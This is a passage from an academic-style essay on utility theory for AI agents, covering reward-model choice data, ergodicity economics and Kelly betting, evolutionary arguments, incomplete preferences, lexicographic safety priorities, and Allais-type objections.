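Disagreement can also produce choice rates that no scores fit. In the earlier example of three board members with cyclic majorities, each plan beats the next one in the cycle by two votes to one. To match these rates, each plan's score would have to be 0.69 higher than the next plan's, which is impossible for all three at once. The best fit gives all three plans the same score and so predicts a tie in every vote.

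Labellers disagree often enough to matter. When several of Whitfill and Slocum's labellers judged the same items, they agreed only about 67% of the time. Some of the disagreement was presumably carelessness and some was real difference of opinion, but a reward model treats both as noise.

### The pony and the bicycles

Savage raised a different objection in a letter to Luce, and it applies even to one person. A boy may choose between a pony, an ordinary bicycle and a better bicycle. He can hardly decide between the pony and either bicycle. He chooses the pony over the ordinary bicycle 55% of the time, and the better bicycle over the pony 55% of the time. But he always chooses the better bicycle over the ordinary one.

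In the Bradley–Terry model, a choice rate of 55% means a utility gap of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. The better bicycle is 0.2 above the pony and the pony is 0.2 above the ordinary bicycle, so the gap between the bicycles must be 0.4. The model then predicts that the boy will choose the better bicycle about 60% of the time. Thurstone's curve also gives 60% if σ is the same for every pair. In fact, the boy chooses the better bicycle every time. Luce and Suppes discussed the example at length in 1965 and conceded that they could not fully accommodate it.

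A pony and a bicycle have different attractions, and the boy may think of different ones on different days. Two bicycles have mostly the same attractions, so he chooses the better one whatever he is thinking about. Choice rates therefore depend on how easy two options are to compare, as well as on how much better one is.

Thurstone's model can fit the example if the boy's opinions of the two bicycles rise and fall together, which makes σ smaller for that pair. If σ is 1 for each pair that includes the pony and 0.1 for the two bicycles, he chooses the better bicycle over 99% of the time. But then we can't work out the utility gap from a choice rate unless we also know σ for that pair.

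This explains why spelling mistakes cause so much trouble for reward models. A response and its corrected copy are like the two bicycles, so raters choose the corrected copy almost every time, even though it is only slightly better. Two entirely different answers to a hard question are more like a pony and a bicycle, and raters may choose the better answer only about 55% of the time, even when it is much better.

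Baccelli and Mongin have a more basic objection. Theorists developed models of random choice for people who have no stable ranking of options, or who make mistakes in acting on one. It would be strange if such people had a precise ranking of preference *differences*. The method also provides the least information about the most consistent agents. A program that always picks its highest-scoring option has choice rates of 0% and 100%, which reveal only the order of its scores.

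### When thinking is costly

A better argument for using choice rates is that agents may make fewer mistakes when the mistakes are more serious. If finding out which option is better takes effort, an agent has reason to make more effort when the difference is larger. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) shows how this can lead to the Bradley–Terry formula.

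Their agent begins with a probability Q(x) of choosing each option x without further thought. Deliberation changes these probabilities to P(x), at a cost that grows with the size of the change. The agent maximises

Σ P(x)U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how much information the agent needs to get from Q to P, and the positive number α determines how much utility each unit of information costs. The best probabilities are

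P(x) = Q(x)e^(αU(x)) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes them add up to 1.

Suppose two options have utilities of 1 and 0, the agent starts out equally likely to choose either, and α is 1. If the agent chooses without thinking, it uses no information and its expected utility is 0.5. If it always chooses the better option, its net value is 0.31, which is a utility of 1 minus 0.69 for the information it uses. It does best by choosing the better option 73% of the time, for a net value of 0.62. The Bradley–Terry model gives the same 73% for a gap of 1, and in general the gap in the Bradley–Terry model is α times the difference in utility.

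The agent need not calculate any of this, which would itself take effort. Ortega and colleagues suppose that it runs out of time at an unpredictable moment and acts on the best plan it has so far. To an outside observer, it looks as if it had traded utility against the effort of thinking. They also describe a simple procedure that produces exactly these choice rates. The agent draws options at random from Q until it accepts one, and the probability of accepting an option depends on its utility. In the example, it always accepts the better option when it draws it and accepts the worse one 37% of the time, so it examines about 1.5 options on average. If α is 3, it accepts the worse option only 5% of the times it draws it, so it examines about 1.9 options on average and ends up with the better one 95% of the time.

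Physicists use the same formula to describe particles at a given temperature, so researchers call α the inverse temperature. At a very high temperature, α is close to 0 and the agent chooses as it would without thinking. At a very low temperature, the agent almost always chooses the best option.

An observer cannot infer α and the utilities separately from choice rates. An agent with a utility gap of 1 and an α of 1 chooses like an agent with a gap of 0.5 and an α of 2. Ortega and colleagues show that two such agents can also assign the same net value to the decision and examine the same number of options on average. Choice rates therefore measure utility in units of the agent's temperature. To compare utilities between two agents, or between the same agent when rested and when tired, we would need to know how the temperatures compare.

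This theory connects choice rates with strength of preference, but only for agents whose information costs have this form. Baccelli and Mongin did not find such a connection in the older axioms. With a single α, the theory does not fit the boy's choices, because it too predicts 60% for the bicycles. It could fit them only if telling two bicycles apart had a lower information cost than comparing either with a pony.

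Developers of language models usually add a similar penalty on purpose, training the model to maximise reward without moving too far from its original behaviour. Here Q is the original model and 1/α is the weight of the penalty. The unit of reward then affects the result. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 7. Doubling every reward without changing the penalty weight would raise that factor to about 55. Whitfill and Slocum therefore rescaled their willingness-to-pay figures to have the same spread as Bradley–Terry scores, so that the penalty would be equally strong in both methods.

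## Utility as long-run growth or reproductive success

Some researchers argue that an agent's circumstances, rather than its tastes, determine its utility function. On this view, an agent that wants as much wealth as possible in the long run has to maximize the average of a particular function of wealth, which depends on how its wealth grows. For example, wealth grows differently for a worker, who still gets the same salary next month after losing a bet, than for an investor, who has less to invest in the next round after losing 40% of her money.

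### One agent's growth rate

Suppose each toss of a fair coin multiplies an agent's wealth by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The two factors average 1.05, so an agent whose utility equals its wealth will take the bet every time. After two rounds, the tosses are equally likely to have multiplied its wealth by 2.25, 0.9, 0.9 or 0.36. These average 1.1025, which is growth of 5% a round, but only one of the four leaves the agent better off.

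In a long series, heads and tails come up about equally often, and each heads-tails pair multiplies wealth by 0.9. A single agent's wealth is therefore multiplied by √0.9, or about 0.95, per round in the long run. After 100 rounds, the average over all possible sequences is about 130 times the starting wealth, because a few sequences produce enormous fortunes. But an agent that gets 50 heads has about half a percent of what it started with. The chance of getting the 56 or more heads needed to come out ahead is about 14%.

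If R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ are the factors in n rounds, the growth factor g per round is the nth root of their product, so

log g = (log R₁ + log R₂ + … + log Rₙ) / n.

As n grows, the right-hand side approaches the expected value of log R. An agent that wants the fastest long-run growth should therefore maximise the expected logarithm of its wealth. Here the expected value of log R is ½ log 1.5 + ½ log 0.6, or about −0.05 a round, so the agent should refuse to stake everything.

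It can do better by staking a fraction F of its wealth each time. The expected logarithm of the growth factor is then

½ log(1 + 0.5F) + ½ log(1 − 0.4F) = ½ log(1 + 0.1F − 0.2F²),

which is highest when 0.1 − 0.4F = 0. The best stake is a quarter of its wealth, for growth of about 0.6% a round. If it stakes half, its wealth changes by a factor of 1.25 or 0.8, which cancel exactly, and with any larger stake it loses money in the long run.

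In 1956, John Kelly worked out what fraction of wealth to bet to maximize its long-run growth. *A Quantum Double-or-Nothing Game* gives his simplest result. If a coin lands heads with probability p, and a bet on heads either doubles the stake or loses it, the best fraction to bet is 2p − 1. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, that is 20%. Gamblers and investors call this rule the Kelly criterion.

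### From dynamics to a utility function

Bernoulli also recommended the logarithm, but he derived it from an assumption about how much an extra ducat is worth to its owner. The physicist Ole Peters argues in *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011) that Bernoulli inadvertently replaced average winnings with one gambler's growth rate over time. Bernoulli can't have intended this, since he also accepted Cramer's square root, which does not give the growth rate of wealth that grows multiplicatively.

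Peters and his collaborators call their approach ergodicity economics. In their usage, a quantity is ergodic if its expected value equals its average over time. In the coin bet, changes in wealth are not ergodic, but changes in the logarithm of wealth are. In *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, Peters and Adamou (2026) generalise this by looking for a function of wealth whose random changes have the same distribution however rich the agent is. If such a function exists, an agent that uses it as its utility function maximises long-run growth by maximising expected utility.

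For wealth that moves continuously, the slope of this function must be inversely proportional to the size of the random fluctuations at each level of wealth:

| Size of the fluctuations | Function to average |
|---|---|
| The same at every level | wealth x |
| Proportional to √x | √x |
| Proportional to x | log x |
| Proportional to e^−x | e^x |

When fluctuations shrink as wealth grows, a poor agent has good reason to take risks, because it is unlikely to lose a fortune once it has one. This can justify averaging e^x, even though an agent that does so looks as if it enjoys gambling.

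The dynamics determine the function except for its zero and unit, so it is cardinal. Peters and Adamou offer their derivation as an alternative to von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which starts from the agent's preferences. They also draw the testable conclusion that people should value the same gamble differently when their wealth grows in a different way.

The required function does not always exist. If the fluctuations are proportional to wealth, Peters and Adamou's conditions require the underlying trend to be proportional to wealth too. An investor who also earns a fixed salary does not meet this requirement, because her salary adds the same amount however rich she is. Their method therefore gives no utility function for this ordinary case.

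Some experimental evidence supports the prediction about people. In *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), Meder and colleagues found that people's choices fitted roughly linear utility when gambles added to their money, and roughly logarithmic utility when gambles multiplied it. Doctor, Wakker and Wang dispute this interpretation in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem* (2020). The subjects made 312 choices in each condition, but only ten, picked at random, counted towards their payment. Doctor and colleagues argue that the analysis should therefore have considered the final payment rather than each gamble in isolation. People also find multiplication harder to judge, and tend to avoid gambles they find hard to judge, which could explain the difference without appeal to growth.

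### Agents that learn to bet

In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) tested what maximising the expected sum of rewards does in the coin bet. Their agent started with 100 and chose what fraction to stake in each round. They trained it for 100,000 episodes with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular learning algorithm, then ran the trained agent 100 times for 1,000 rounds each.

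One agent trained on the changes in its wealth, and another on the changes in the logarithm of its wealth. A third trained on the changes in a transformation of its wealth that was learned from data. The learning method estimates from a recorded run how large the changes in wealth are at each level of wealth, then rescales wealth so that the changes are about equally large at every level.

| What the agent trained on | Median final wealth | Mean final wealth |
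|---|---|---|
| Changes in wealth | 0.00025 | 115 |
| Changes in log wealth | 5,645 | 15,883 |
| Changes in the learned function | 17,517 | 956,884 |

The medians are more informative than the means, which a few lucky runs dominate. When Baumann and colleagues ran the first agent a million times, its mean rose from 115 to about 48,000. The other two agents did far better than the first, but they probably did not find the best stake, because an agent that always staked a quarter would have a median of about 50,000. An exponential transformation, which is common in research on cautious agents, made the agent stake nothing.

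The method's other tests were on standard control problems, with the older algorithm REINFORCE as the baseline. In a test where the agent balances a pole on a cart, Baumann and colleagues doubled the pole's length after training and ran the test for 200 steps instead of 100. The transformed version did slightly better. In a test where a robot arm reaches for a target, they lengthened part of the arm by half after training, and only the transformed version still worked. These results are from five runs, and they show that the agents coped better with a changed body, not that they achieved faster growth. Baumann and colleagues suggest that transformed rewards may simply be easier to learn from.

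Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe two further methods. The first adds the growth rate, estimated from a sliding window of recent rewards, to the usual objective, with a weight that the designer chooses. With all the weight on growth, an agent trained this way learned a winning strategy in the coin bet. The method also beat a standard algorithm at balancing the pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. The second method makes the agent face the same choice repeatedly within one training episode, so that it experiences the compounding. If the agent can keep its wealth or take the 1.5-or-0.6 gamble, and the chance of the bad result varies, an agent that maximises expected wealth switches to the safe option when this chance reaches about 56%, while one that maximises growth switches at about 44%. Agents trained on single choices switched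 at the expected-wealth threshold, and repetition moved them close to the growth threshold.

So far, researchers have tried all three methods only in fairly simple environments. According to the 2026 paper, nobody has a good measure of how far ordinary benchmarks depart from ergodicity, so it is unclear how often the problem arises.

### A justification without psychology

Baumann and colleagues argued in 2023 that this approach is more general than the usual explanations of risk aversion because it applies even to "machines devoid of a psyche". The designer of a trading program could work out the right curvature for its utility function from how its money grows, without attributing feelings about risk to the program or copying its owner's choices among lotteries.

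This is an attractive feature, but the designer must still decide that she wants long-run growth, and which quantity should grow. The method also requires a quantity that compounds. The number of parcels a robot delivers grows by addition, so under the theory the designer should use ordinary additive rewards.

The 2026 paper opens with the example of a delivery robot. A direct route earns 90 points, but on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone in a crowd destroys the robot. A safe route earns 80. The direct route has the higher average for one trip, about 89 points, but a robot that always takes it will eventually be destroyed. This is a good argument against considering one trip at a time, but not against maximising expected reward. A robot that maximised its expected total over a long series of trips would take the safe route until the last 11, when the future points at risk are too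 few to justify earning less per trip.

The right utility function also depends on whether agents share their money. Peters and Adamou accept ordinary averages when many agents pool their results. Suppose three trading programs each stake everything on a separate coin, then divide the total equally after every round. Their wealth grows by about 1.6% a round in the long run, although each would be ruined alone. With many programs, the rate approaches 5%. A designer might therefore give a program logarithmic utility if it works alone and nearly linear utility if it is one of thousands that pool their money.

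### Why the long run may not settle the matter

Samuelson was the best-known critic of the growth criterion. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he accepted that an investor who follows it will almost certainly be richer after enough rounds than one who does not. But he denied that this makes the criterion the best strategy for everyone, however many rounds there are.

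The coin bet shows why. These are the best stakes for agents with four utility functions, however many rounds they play:

| Utility | Best stake | Growth of average wealth | Long-run growth of one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | all | 5% | −5.1% |
| √x | a half | 2.5% | 0% |
| log x | a quarter | 1.25% | 0.62% |
| −1/x | about an eighth | 0.62% | 0.47% |

The square-root agent stakes half even though it does not expect its wealth to grow in a typical run, because it values the small chance of a fortune more than the logarithmic agent does. If it staked a quarter instead, its expected utility would be about 14% lower after 100 rounds and 79% lower after 1,000. The growth strategy therefore approximates this agent's best strategy less well as the number of rounds increases. As Samuelson put it, the growth strategy is suboptimal for every power utility function other than the logarithm and never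 a good approximation.

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends Kelly betting as a practical method but concedes that it maximises only logarithmic utility. To show how badly it can go, he simulates an investor who starts with 1,000 and makes 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14% of the stake. Over 1,000 trials, the median final wealth was 17,269, and wealth grew more than a hundredfold in 166 trials, but the worst trial left only 18. Staking half as much lowered the median to 8,043 and raised the worst result to 145. Ziemba notes that halving the stakes corresponds roughly to a utility of −1/x, so an investor who prefers to do so has a different attitude to risk from one with logarithmic utility.

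Long-run growth can also take many rounds to show. An agent that stakes a quarter of its wealth on each round of the coin bet has only about a 69% chance of being ahead after 100 rounds, and needs nearly 900 rounds for a 95% chance. A single toss has no long run. Abramowitz (2025), in *Capital Games and Growth Equilibria*, which extends the growth approach to game theory, accepts that whether to take a one-off bet is indeterminate until we know what decisions will follow it.

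Peters and Adamou mainly object that expected utility averages over possible worlds, only one of which will happen. They conclude that "expected utility maximisers don't maximise utility", unless their utility function happens to be the one that fits the dynamics. Doctor and colleagues reply that expected utility theory does not concern averages over time or across people. It ranks probability distributions, even for a decision one person makes once, and the justifications by Ramsey, Savage, and von Neumann and Morgenstern do not assume ergodicity. This reply seems right. The agent with linear utility in the coin bet has strange but consistent preferences. It correctly expects almost certain ruin and accepts this for a tiny chance of an astronomical fortune.

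Doctor and colleagues also give a counterexample to growth as a criterion. You have $10,000 and face three rounds. Process A divides your wealth by 1,000 each round, which leaves you with less than a cent. Process B multiplies it by 10 each round, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dividing it by 10^200,000. B gives you a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. Yet the expected change in the base-10 logarithm of your wealth is −3 per round for A and about −19 for B, so the growth criterion favours A.

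Over tens of thousands of rounds, B would almost certainly be a disaster, so a defender could answer that the criterion is meant for long sequences. But then it does not apply to three rounds. The example is an equal problem for anyone who accepts logarithmic utility as a matter of taste. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so such an agent would refuse any chance of losing everything, however small, and would violate the continuity axiom.

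Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories in a standard investment problem. If shares have an expected return μ and volatility σ, and a safe asset returns r, an investor should put this fraction of her wealth in shares:

θ = (μ − r) / (γσ²)

Here γ measures her aversion to risk. Maximising growth gives the same formula with γ = 1, so it is one member of the expected-utility family. With returns of 8% and 2% and a volatility of 20%, she should put 150% of her wealth in shares under the growth criterion, which means borrowing. If γ is 3, she should put in 50%. Toda adds that people also earn and spend money throughout their lives, and that ergodicity economics has produced no solution to even a three-period problem of this kind. His title overstates the case, since he derives a testable prediction from the theory, but the gap is serious.

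### What natural selection would fix

Offspring multiply too, so similar reasoning applies in biology. *Evolutionary rationality of risk preference* (Fan, Tao and Li, 2022) models individuals that each choose once between two options. Each individual has 1 − w + wa offspring, where a is the reward and w is how much of its reproductive success depends on the choice. All individuals that make the same choice in a generation get the same reward. Selection then favours the option with the higher geometric mean number of offspring, which is also the option with the higher expected logarithm of that number.

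If the options are a reward of 1 for sure and our coin bet, w plays the same role as the stake. Gamblers take over the population if w is below a half and die out if it is above. Selection favours near-neutrality to risk when little is at stake and the caution of logarithmic utility when survival depends on the choice. But if every gambler tossed its own coin, a large population of gamblers would grow by 5% a generation even with w equal to 1. Selection would then favour maximising the ordinary average, as it does for trading programs that pool their money.

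Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, argues that evolution would produce utilities instead of fixed responses because utilities help individuals adapt. He considers a choice among options whose payoffs follow unknown probability distributions, like a row of unfamiliar slot machines. An individual whose utility is its expected number of offspring can learn which option is best with a simple rule of thumb, without any beliefs about probabilities, and any rule that is optimal for every distribution must behave as if it had this utility function. This would fix the curvature of the utility function. For example, if one, two and three units of food lead to 2, 3 and 3.5 offspring, the second unit must add twice as much utility as the third.

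Netzer (2009), in *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk*, interprets the slope of the utility function differently. In his model, utility should rise most steeply where an individual often has to choose and mistakes do serious harm. An animal that often chooses between four berries and five, and hardly ever between 40 and 41, benefits from a scale that is steep around five, even if every berry adds the same amount to its reproductive success. The slope then measures how sensitive the animal needs to be to differences in that range. Someone who read it as reproductive value would wrongly conclude that the fifth berry matters more than the forty-first.

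Neither model establishes that humans have such a function. Vromen (2003) argues in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis* that Robson's scenarios leave out relevant ideas from other evolutionary theorists, and that taking these ideas seriously leads to a different picture of human behaviour.

The analogy with training an AI system is only partial. Training usually adjusts an agent to increase its average reward over many separate episodes. This resembles selection among individuals that each toss their own coin, so it favours risk-neutrality about total reward, as the first PPO agent illustrates. A designer who wants an agent to have the risk aversion of logarithmic utility has to build it into the objective.

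Another evolutionary argument applies better to artificial agents. Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, ask why we care about food for its own sake and not only about offspring. They answer that evolution has established over a long history that food is good for us, while an individual knows where the food is. Rewarding a chess program for captures works in the same way, since the designer knows that captures usually help and the program sees the actual board. Such a program may put captures before winning, much as people sacrifice offspring for other goods, a behavior noted in the slides for *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*.

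## The case against a single cardinal utility

Critics of cardinal utility object that one number per outcome cannot describe every reasonable set of preferences, though few deny that numbers can describe some. Most critics reject one of the vNM axioms, and others doubt that a rational agent has to maximise anything.

### Values with no common scale

Von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves had doubts about the completeness axiom, calling it "very dubious" whether treating it as valid is appropriate (quoted in McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). The mathematician Robert Aumann thought all the axioms were implausible as descriptions of people, but found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

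Suppose a traveller is choosing between Lisbon, which is cheaper, and Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. She thinks it is reasonable to give architecture anywhere from 40% to 60% of the weight, with the rest going to price.

| | Architecture | Cheapness | Score with 60% on architecture | Score with 40% on architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Barcelona | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
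| Lisbon with a small discount | 4 | 8.5 | 5.8 | 6.7 |

If she prefers one city to another only when it ranks higher under every reasonable weighting, she has a preferential gap between Lisbon and Barcelona, like the curator with the vase and the manuscript. With the small discount, she still has no preference between the two cities.

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, kept a single utility function but required less of it. If the agent prefers one lottery to another, the preferred lottery must have the higher expected utility, and if the agent is indifferent between them, their expected utilities must be equal. But a lottery can have the higher expected utility without being preferred. (One of the paper's theorems was false as stated, and Aumann corrected it in 1964, partly by strengthening the continuity condition.) The average of the traveller's two scores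 is a function of this kind. It gives 6 to both cities and 6.25 to Lisbon with the discount, so if she maximises it, she will never choose an option when she prefers another that is available. But it also ranks the discounted Lisbon above Barcelona, although she does not prefer it.

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, avoid this by using a whole set of utility functions, U. The agent likes P at least as much as Q if and only if every function in the set agrees:

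P ≿ Q if and only if EU(P) ≥ EU(Q) for every u in U.

In an earlier draft, posted under the pseudonym Manolo (2002), they object that nobody can recover an agent's preferences from Aumann's single function, whereas the set contains exactly the same information as the preferences. They prove that such a set exists if the agent satisfies independence and a slightly stronger continuity axiom, and the prizes meet a technical condition. The set is unique except for changes that do not affect the verdict, such as adding a function that weights architecture at 50%. However, McCarthy and colleagues show that for some very complicated collections of options, independence and the usual continuity axiom do not guarantee that any such set exists.

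This approach keeps cardinal utility but drops the assumption that there is only one utility function. Oddly, it can require an agent to prefer a gamble to a certain option without preferring any of the gamble's outcomes to that option. Suppose Porto scores 5.9 on both weightings. The traveller prefers neither Lisbon nor Barcelona to Porto, since each scores only 5.6 on one of the weightings. But a coin toss between Lisbon and Barcelona averages 6 on both, so she must prefer the toss to Porto.

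### Hard choices for AI agents

The philosopher Ruth Chang calls a choice hard when neither option is better and the two are not equally good. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that current AI agents cannot recognise such choices because their designers build them to optimise. A self-driving car, for example, typically picks the trajectory with the best weighted sum of safety, comfort, progress and other objectives. Engineers set the weights by testing, and nobody claims they are the morally correct ones. Once the weights are set, the car always treats one of any two trajectories as better or both as equally good.

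Some programs instead list every option that cannot be improved in one respect without a loss in another. That does not identify hard choices either. Wang points out that preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake can both be on such a list, though nobody finds it hard to choose between them. An agent's uncertainty about what to do is also not a reliable sign of a hard choice, because an agent may be uncertain when two options are equally good or when it lacks information.

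Wang thinks this matters for training too. If someone picks Lisbon, she may have preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or deliberated until she came to prefer it. A reward model trained on her choices treats all three as evidence of the same preference.

Wang explores a solution in which an agent has several reward models with slightly different weights. If they all rank the same option highest, the agent chooses it, and if they disagree, the agent reports that the choice is hard. This is a practical version of the set of utility functions, so a program can represent incomplete preferences, and the limitation comes from how designers build agents now. Wang sees a further problem. People can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating, but an agent could do the same only if it had the autonomy to change its own objectives.

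Using several models also replaces one questionable number with two. The traveller's limits of 40% and 60% are as precise as a single weight of 50%, and they imply that a discount settles her choice as soon as Lisbon's score for cheapness passes 10. Her values are unlikely to be that exact.

A defender of completeness can say that there is a correct weight and the agent doesn't know it. If the agent considers the two weightings equally likely to be correct, it should maximise the average score, which is a single utility function again. Wang rejects this view, and it seems wrong about some cases. Sartre described a student who had to choose between fighting the Nazis and caring for his mother, and knowing exactly what each choice would lead to might not have made the decision easier.

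A more practical reply is that a car has to choose some action. A function like Aumann's lets it act quickly without going against a settled preference, and Wang accepts that handing every hard choice to the driver would be dangerous. The reply is weaker when an agent influences important decisions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) worry that a system with complete preferences might reliably steer people towards particular careers or kinds of society before they had formed a preference of their own. Incomplete preferences would avoid this, and Thornley's rule shows that they need not make the system exploitable.

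### Goals that take strict priority

An agent that violates continuity may still have complete preferences. For example, a hospital robot might put patients' safety before speed, however much time it could save. In 1954, Melvin Hausner showed that an agent that satisfies the other three axioms still maximises expected utility, but that the utility of an outcome may be a list of numbers. The agent compares these lists lexicographically, so later numbers matter only if the earlier ones are equal.

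*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a simple case in which two numbers are enough to represent an agent's preferences. Under its "Safety First" axiom, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery. Like the mail robot's absolute rule against risking an injury, this violates continuity, provided the agent prefers some safe outcomes to others.

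Suppose continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, and the other axioms hold throughout. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that the agent's utilities then have the form

u(o) = (0, v(o)) if o is safe
u(o) = (−1, 0) if o is the disaster,

where v is an ordinary vNM utility function. When the agent averages these pairs, the first number is minus the probability of disaster. Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, had proved a related theorem for preferences that are continuous on only part of the options.

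The main result of Shakerinava and colleagues is about agents that act repeatedly. They assume that the agent's preferences are memoryless, in the sense described earlier, unless an event ends the interaction, in which case nothing afterwards matters. An agent satisfies this condition and Hausner's three axioms if and only if its utility has the form

u(e·h) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(h),

where e is an event, h is what follows it, and the utility of an empty history is zero. This resembles the formula for ordinary rewards, but r(e) is now a list of rewards and Γ(e) is a table of multipliers in place of a discount factor. The table has zeros wherever a lower-priority goal could affect a higher one, so a large reward for speed can never compensate for less safety. In the case with a single disaster, an event's reward counts only to the extent that the agent is likely to remain safe. If a step earns 3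 and the future carries a 10% risk of disaster, the step adds 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 to the second number.

They illustrate the theory with an agent moving through a small map for four steps. Leaving certain places carries a 10% chance of disaster, and some other places give rewards. From one starting point, the agent should go left and give up a high reward on the right, because the left is safer. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it should go right for the reward.

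For example, suppose the left route passes one dangerous place and has a reward of 2, while the right route passes two and has a reward of 50. The agent has a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and collecting the reward on the left, so that route is worth (−0.1, 1.8). On the right the chance is 81%, so that route is worth (−0.19, 40.5). The agent goes left because −0.1 is greater than −0.19. If the right route had only one dangerous place, it would be worth (−0.1, 45), and the agent would go right.

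In any problem with finitely many plans, a single utility with a large enough penalty for disaster produces the same choice as strict priority, but the size of the penalty needed depends on the environment. In this example, the agent would also go left with a penalty of more than 430. If the reward on the right were 5,000, the penalty would have to be about 45,000. A robot whose designer had set it at 1,000 would then take the more dangerous route.

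However, an agent that follows strict priority and estimates the risks of two options as 10.0001% and 10% will give up any reward to avoid the extra 0.0001%, even if the difference is an error in its estimate. Speed would then hardly ever affect the hospital robot's choice of route, because two routes are rarely exactly equally safe. Some algorithms ignore small losses in the more important goal, but this means accepting a little risk for a reward, which strict priority was supposed to forbid. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals that cannot be traded off may be uncommon in practice, and that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Their framework seems most useful for a requirement that an agent can meet with certainty, such as staying inside a test environment.

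### Requirements on an average

Designers often want an agent to maximise one reward while keeping the average of another above some limit. Bowling and colleagues show that this perfectly ordinary kind of objective can violate independence. In their example, an agent chooses twice between actions L and R. Suppose a taxi earns the following amounts of money, and that the second reward is the amount of energy it has left over from its budget. (The history LR is not needed.)

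| History | Money | Energy left over |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 10 | −1 |
| RL | 6 | 1 |
| RR | 2 | 1 |

The owner wants as much money as possible, as long as the average energy left over is not negative. She prefers an even chance of RL or RR, which averages 4 in money and 1 in energy, to LL, which leaves negative energy on average. Now suppose a coin toss determines whether the taxi gets the option she picked or RR. Her original choice now averages 3 in money and 1 in energy, while LL averages 6 in money and 0 in energy. Both meet the energy requirement, so she now prefers LL. Independence forbids this reversal, because the added chance of RR is the same in both cases.

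For the same reason, the owner can strictly prefer a coin toss to either of its possible results. Always choosing RL earns 6, and always choosing LL breaks the rule, but tossing a coin between them earns 8 on average and keeps exactly to the budget. An expected-utility maximiser never needs to randomise in this way.

Putting a weight on energy does not restore a single utility, because no weight makes the taxi prefer the toss. At a weight of 2, LL is worth 10 − 2 = 8 and RL is worth 6 + 2 = 8. The toss is then one of the best options, but so is choosing LL every time, which breaks the rule. At a higher weight the taxi always chooses RL, and at a lower weight it always chooses LL.

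A better reply is to ask what the owner cares about. If she has an annual energy budget, she can treat a whole year as the outcome and assign a low utility to years in which the taxi exceeds the budget. Her preferences may then satisfy independence. Her original rule would let her toss a coin in January and have the taxi use too much energy all year on heads, because it would have used less than its budget on tails. This is acceptable if she has thousands of taxis that share a budget, but it makes little sense for one.

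### Allais and risk-weighted utility

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais published the best-known objection to independence. Many people would rather have $1 million for sure than an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But they would also rather have a 10% chance of $5 million than an 11% chance of $1 million. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires 0.11 times the utility of $1 million to exceed 0.10 times the utility of $5 million plus 0.01 times the utility of nothing, and the second requires the opposite.

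The philosopher Lara Buchak holds that such choices can be rational. In her theory, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that improvement. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might have r(p) = p², which gives uncertain improvements less weight than expected utility does.

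Suppose nothing, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The sure million is worth 1. The alternative has a 99% chance of at least $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, so it is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901, and the agent takes the sure million. In the other choice, the 11% chance of $1 million is worth 0.0121 and the 10% chance of $5 million is worth 0.02, so the agent takes the chance of $5 million. Buchak's theory therefore accounts for both choices, and its utilities are still cardinal, because she rejects only the assumption that an agent must average them by probability.

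Defenders of independence usually respond to such choices by redescribing the outcomes. Someone who gets nothing after turning down a sure million also feels regret, so her outcome is worse than that of someone who gets nothing but never had the chance. This is plausible for people, but a designer would need a reason to build regret into a trading program. For a machine, the defender would do better to argue that the designer should not copy choices that violate independence. Bowling and colleagues similarly distinguish people's goals from how they pursue them, so experiments in which people violate the axioms do not prove that their goals violate them.

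Some alternatives to averaging can also lead to poor choices. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that maximises its average total reward minus a penalty for variance. It first receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses whether to receive another 0 or 1. With a large enough penalty, it chooses whichever reward it did not get the first time, so its total is always 1. Bowling and colleagues point out that a designer can produce this behaviour with ordinary rewards that depend on what happened first. But she should probably not want to, because the agent's total would be 1 or 2 if it always took the 1. It gives up reward to make its total more predictable, which Buchak's agent would not do.

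### Settling for good enough

Herbert Simon objected to maximisation itself. He thought that people usually "satisfice", which means that they take the first option they find that meets some standard. A satisficer needs to know only whether an option is good enough, so she can do without a cardinal utility function or even a complete ranking.

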